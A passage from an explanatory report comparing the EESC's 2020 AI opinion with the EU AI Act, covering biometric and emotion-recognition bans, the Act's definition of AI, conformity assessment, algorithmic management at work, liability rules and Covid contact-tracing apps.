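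- Special treaty terms exempt Denmark and Ireland from some of the biometric rules for police.

The categorisation ban also leaves out gender, which the Committee had listed in 2021.

### Emotion recognition after the Act

The ban on emotion recognition comes closest to the 2020 opinion, which had singled out the workplace. The reasoning is also similar. In its recital on the subject, the European Union cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and lists their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had described much the same problems.

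The Act also deals with the definition that worried the Committee. Article 3 defines biometric data as data from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and omits the GDPR's words about unique identification. Under a recital, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR's definition, which complicates this. But the same recital also states that biometric data can be used to recognise emotions, and recitals cannot override an article. The better reading is that a system can process biometric data under the Act even if it cannot identify anybody.

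Two days after the bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission formally adopted them that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They extend the workplace ban to recruitment and probation, as HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports. The inclusion of recruitment matters here because the Committee's examples included job interviews.

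Under the guidelines, whether the ban applies also depends heavily on where a person is. A call centre may use voice recordings to track its customers' emotions, but not its employees'. An online language course may use emotion detection, and an employer may infer feelings from written text alone, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*. Systems that detect pain or fatigue are outside the ban because the Act treats these as physical states.

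The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* finds it unclear whether the ban covers products in which emotion recognition is a secondary feature, such as meeting transcription software that can also infer the speakers' emotions. If the ban doesn't cover them, a company could presumably add emotion recognition to almost any office tool.

The Act's reasons don't explain why the ban is limited to work and education. Weak science is a problem wherever someone uses the system, so the European Union added a reason specific to those settings, the imbalance of power between the people using the system and those it monitors. But other recitals describe a significant imbalance of power in policing, and call migrants particularly vulnerable and dependent on the authorities. An asylum seeker has at least as much to lose from a false reading as an office worker. Police and border officials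 may nevertheless use AI as "polygraphs or similar tools", where other law permits, under the rules for high-risk systems.

### Whether listing a practice makes it normal

Annex III lists remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes and emotion recognition as high-risk wherever the Act doesn't ban them. The Committee had warned in 2021 that the high-risk list could lead to the "normalisation and mainstreaming" of heavily criticised practices with doubtful benefits (the English wording is from *EESC approves Catelijne Muller's Opinion on the EU AI Act*). A company whose emotion detector meets every requirement can advertise it as compliant with EU law, and customers may take that to mean that it works.

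The Act partly addresses the Committee's warning in a recital, which states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful under other legislation and names polygraphs and emotion detection as examples. Without a ban, leaving these systems off the list would have been worse for the people they assess. The warning is therefore a much stronger argument for a ban than against the list.

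The warning does have some basis, however. The 2026 amendments, first proposed by the European Commission, created official codes for the types of AI that outside assessors can apply to examine. Code AIB 0203 covers emotion recognition systems. An assessor may soon be able to confirm that such a system meets the Act's requirements, even though a recital in the Act expresses doubt about the science behind these systems.

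The same amendments left the biometric bans and the biometric entries in Annex III unchanged but added two bans to Article 5, both in force since 2 December 2026. One covers AI that makes realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. Both apply to systems built for the purpose and to systems whose makers could foresee such output and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The lawmakers cited the spread of "nudification" apps as a reason, so the bans put human-in-command into practice by refusing a technology already in wide use.

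The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that national authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It describes the system of supervision as highly fragmented. The delay to the high-risk rules also applies to biometric systems, so until December 2027 a shop that scans its customers' faces for signs of boredom must comply with data protection law but not with the Act's rules on accuracy, testing or human oversight.

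## The definition of AI, continuous assessment and work

### What counts as AI

The White Paper defined AI as "a collection of technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power". The EESC raised two objections that seem to contradict each other. It said that this definition would cover every piece of software ever written, and that the Commission's view of AI was too narrow.

Both complaints can be true, because the first is about the wording of the definition and the second is about what the Commission planned to do with it. A payroll program takes data (hours worked), applies an algorithm (multiply by the hourly wage) and runs on a computer, so it fits the wording. But the Commission's plans mostly suited systems that learn patterns from large amounts of data. For example, it wanted rules on training data, but a program that experts wrote rule by rule has no training data and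 can still wrongly refuse someone a benefit.

The Committee overstated its second complaint when it claimed that the White Paper left many promising systems out of regulation altogether. The Commission described machine learning as only a subset of AI, and a footnote in the White Paper quotes the High-Level Expert Group's definition, which covers systems that "use symbolic rules" as well as those that learn.

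The Committee wanted Europe to promote "hybrid systems", which combine learning from data with explicit knowledge and reasoning. For example, a hybrid system for prescribing drugs might learn from past records which dose tends to work, then check each suggestion against pharmacists' written rules on maximum doses and dangerous combinations. If it suggested ten times the safe dose, a rule would block the suggestion, and the doctor could read that rule. The Commission had already suggested that combining the two approaches could make results easier to explain. The Committee thought it could also speed up and constrain learning, and help people verify what a model had learned.

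Someone has to write the rules, however, and the rules only prevent errors that their author foresaw. Since 2020 the fastest progress has come from language models trained on enormous amounts of data, which doesn't support the Committee's case for hybrid systems. But many of these models now use calculators and other rule-based tools, so they are hybrids in a loose sense.

The AI Act adopted a different definition. Under the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs might be forecasts, text, suggestions or decisions. The system may adapt after deployment but doesn't have to.

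The AI Act's definition depends on the word "infers". A payroll program that only applies a formula someone gave it doesn't infer anything, so it isn't AI. A recital confirms that the Act excludes systems that automatically execute rules written solely by people, and includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge or learn from data. This deals with both of the Committee's complaints but leaves the boundary unclear, because a program that "reasons" from hand-written knowledge and one that "executes" hand-written rules can contain much the same code.

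Neither the White Paper nor the opinion addressed general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can draft a letter, write software or rank job applicants. OpenAI had published GPT-3, an early model of this kind, weeks before the Committee voted. The Commission and the Committee both wanted to classify AI by its use, but a general-purpose model has no single use. The Commission's 2021 draft had no rules for these models either.

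The final AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

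### Checks before and after a system goes on sale

The Committee doubted that testing high-risk AI before it goes on sale would be enough, even if the tests were regular. It argued that an AI system includes both the software and the people and organisations around it.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to flag claims that may be fraudulent. Each month the system flags 1,000 claims, of which 600 are fraudulent and 400 are honest. Caseworkers spend an hour on each flagged claim and clear 360 of the honest claimants, so 40 people wrongly lose their benefits. The office then cuts staff and allows ten minutes per claim. The remaining caseworkers start to trust the flags and clear only 80 honest claimants, so 320 people wrongly lose their benefits.

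The harm has grown eightfold without any change in the software. An assessor who retested the system would find the same error rate and pass it.

The Committee instead proposed a "continuous, systematic socio-technical approach", in which policymakers, academics, unions, businesses and others would work together. This is hard to turn into law because a company needs to know when it may start selling its product, and an approach doesn't give it a test to pass. The company that makes the software also has little control over how many caseworkers the office employs.

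The Committee's account of the White Paper was also a little unfair, because the Commission had planned for continuous market surveillance by national authorities as well as assessments before sale. Still, authorities that looked only at the software would have missed the problem in the benefits office.

The AI Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Four of the Act's duties would work differently in the benefits office.

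| Duty | Who carries it out | When | Would it catch the rushed reviews? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Usually the provider | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | No, because the software is the same |
| Risk management (Article 9) | The provider | Throughout the system's life | Only if the provider foresees them or hears about them |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | The provider, partly with data from deployers | After sale | Perhaps, if the office reports how often staff overturn flags |
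| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use, with updates when circumstances change | Probably, if the office updates it honestly |

Deployers must also assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An office that gives its staff ten minutes to do an hour's work arguably breaks this rule.

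The fundamental rights impact assessment comes closest to what the Committee wanted, because the deployer has to describe how it will use the system, whom this may harm and how people will supervise it. But most private companies don't have to do one. The duty covers only public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or price life and health insurance, so a supermarket chain that uses AI to choose which employees to dismiss is exempt.

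Providers generally assess their own systems for the uses listed in Annex III, and an outside body is involved only for some biometric systems. In its 2021 opinion, the Committee asked for outside checks on all high-risk AI. Self-assessment is quicker and cheaper, and the provider knows the system best, but the provider also loses money if the system fails the assessment. An independent assessor would remove that conflict of interest, but would not have helped the people who lost their benefits, because the problem began after the assessment.

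### Workers and the software that manages them

The Committee complained that the White Paper had no strategy for AI's effect on work, although the Commission's 2018 strategy had promised one. The Commission had written that involving the "social partners" (employers' organisations and trade unions) would be crucial, but it did not explain how to involve them.

The Committee wanted employers to hold talks with workers, including freelancers, the self-employed and gig workers, before introducing AI. It also wanted unions and employers to negotiate the rules on access to worker data. It argued that involving workers early would make systems more usable and help them comply with workers' rights. This is plausible, since the people who do a job often know why a new tool won't work, and acting on their advice costs an employer less before it has paid for the tool.

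Employers worry about delay and duplicated rules. A 2002 EU directive already requires many of them to consult workers' representatives about substantial changes to how work is organised. The Committee also weakened its demand by adding that the talks should follow "applicable national rules and practices". With that qualification, the demand would change little in countries with strong works councils and might change nothing where they are weak.

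Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains from the technology. The sample is small, but the result suggests that employers need not choose between job quality and productivity.

The Committee also asked the Commission to treat AI for firing and evaluating workers as high-risk, alongside AI for recruitment. The White Paper's exception for "situations impacting workers' rights" would presumably have covered dismissal, so the Commission had already met part of this request. It was less certain that the exception covered evaluation, because a low score from a monitoring system may hurt someone's prospects for years without affecting any particular legal right.

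Annex III removes the doubt because, besides recruitment, it covers AI intended for decisions on working terms, promotion and termination, for allocating tasks based on personal behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. It refers to "work-related contractual relationships", which can include the freelancers and gig workers the Committee mentioned.

The Act does much less for social dialogue. From December 2027, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work, but need not negotiate with them or ask their opinion. The European Union's *Recital 92* keeps existing duties to consult but adds no new ones. Pape (2026) writes in *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, that the Act requires employers only to inform workers and ensure human oversight.

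The Act's definition of AI leaves another gap. If a warehouse uses a program with hand-written rules to set exhausting shifts and punish workers who fall behind, the employment entries in Annex III don't apply. The program isn't AI under Article 3(1) because it doesn't infer anything, though this makes little difference to the workers. Data protection law does apply, but Aloisi and De Stefano point out that a system can comply with it and still impose unreasonable targets.

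The EU has been discussing wider rules on "algorithmic management", meaning software that assigns tasks, sets schedules, monitors workers or helps to decide their pay and dismissal, whether or not it counts as AI. The European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports that computer programs monitor the performance of 26.5% of EU workers. Fewer than half of workers said their employer had told them about its use of digital technologies.

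In that resolution, Parliament recommended that employers consult workers about any new or updated system that directly affects pay, evaluation, tasks or working time. This is close to what the Committee had asked for in 2020. Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to its own summary. Employers' groups had asked members to reject the annex containing the recommendations (Orgalim, *Joint statement on the European Parliament's INL on AI at work*, 2025).

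It is less clear whether Parliament asked for a law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reported that members had removed the call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. The adopted text still requests "a proposal on algorithmic management in the workplace" once the Commission has assessed the likely effects, and Pape reads it as a call for a directive. The Commission's reply of March 2026 restated a general commitment to respond with legislation, subject to consulting the social partners, but announced no specific law. A parliamentary source quoted in Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026) called the reply "real doublespeak".

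The Committee returned to the subject that same month with a new opinion on AI and algorithmic management. Its *How the EESC wants AI to improve Europe's working life* (2026) presents the opinion as a roadmap for strengthening workers' rights. In July the Commission began a second round of consultation on a planned Quality Jobs Act. The Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring among the act's aims. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December 2026. Parliament and the Council would then have to agree on it.

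The Platform Work Directive of 2024 strengthens gig workers' rights by entitling them to information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so a day before the deadline.

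### Legal personality and liability

The Committee firmly opposed giving AI any form of legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit. In 2017 the European Parliament had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for any damage they cause.

The Committee's objection was moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. For example, a delivery company might register each of its robots as a legal person with €10,000 in the bank. If one robot caused an accident that cost the victim €1 million, and only the robot were liable, the victim would get €10,000. The company would keep its profits and have little reason to buy safer robots.

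The Committee had the better argument against making robots electronic persons. A defender of the idea could reply that companies are already legal persons, and their shareholders usually lose no more than they invested. Lawmakers could also require every robot to carry enough insurance to pay its victims, which might help when nobody can tell which of several firms was at fault. But insurance doesn't require legal personality. Car owners must insure their cars, even though cars aren't legal persons. In October 2020 Parliament itself took the position that AI systems have no legal personality, and the AI Act gives them none.

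This leaves people and companies liable, but a victim still has to prove a case against one of them. The Commission had warned in the White Paper that someone injured by an AI product might struggle to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. In September 2022 it proposed two directives to help victims. One, the AI Liability Directive, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw this proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

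The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so its manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

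The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover discrimination or lost earnings that result from a rejected job application. An applicant unfairly rejected by a recruitment system must rely on equality law, data protection law or national rules on fault, where the abandoned directive could have helped.

### Coronavirus apps

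The last part of the opinion dealt with the pandemic, and especially with apps that warn people who have been near someone infected. The Committee proposed four questions for any use of AI against the virus:

1. Is it effective and reliable?
2. Do less invasive solutions exist?
3. Do its benefits outweigh the social, ethical and fundamental rights concerns?
4. Can a responsible trade-off be achieved between conflicting rights and freedoms?

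It added that nobody should be forced to use such a system. Most contact-tracing apps would probably not count as AI under the later Act, because they used Bluetooth to record nearby phones and a fixed formula to calculate the risk. The questions are sensible for any technology, but the third and fourth overlap a lot.

An app can send records of people's contacts to a central database or keep them on each person's phone. Germany switched from the central design to the less invasive phone-based one in April 2020, while France kept a central system.

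The Committee was too pessimistic about how well a contact-tracing app would work. It cited early simulations that raised serious doubts about whether an app would slow the virus, even if 80% or 90% of people used it. Researchers led from the University of Oxford later estimated that the app for England and Wales, which about 28% of the population used regularly, prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last months of 2020, depending on the method. Both figures are uncertain, but either would be hard to reconcile with the app having had no effect.

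The Committee also predicted that emergency measures like these "will in practice never go away". This was wrong about the apps. The Netherlands switched off CoronaMelder in April 2022, Italy closed Immuni at the end of that year, and Germany stopped sending warnings through its Corona-Warn-App in spring 2023. It probably helped that the apps were voluntary and people could delete them.

The related worry about "function creep", in which an organisation collects data for one purpose and uses it for another, was better founded. In late 2021 police in the German city of Mainz obtained data from Luca, a private app for checking in to restaurants, to find witnesses to a fatal fall, although German law reserved the data for fighting infections. The EU's digital Covid certificate expired in June 2023, but the World Health Organization took over its technology for a global system of health certificates.
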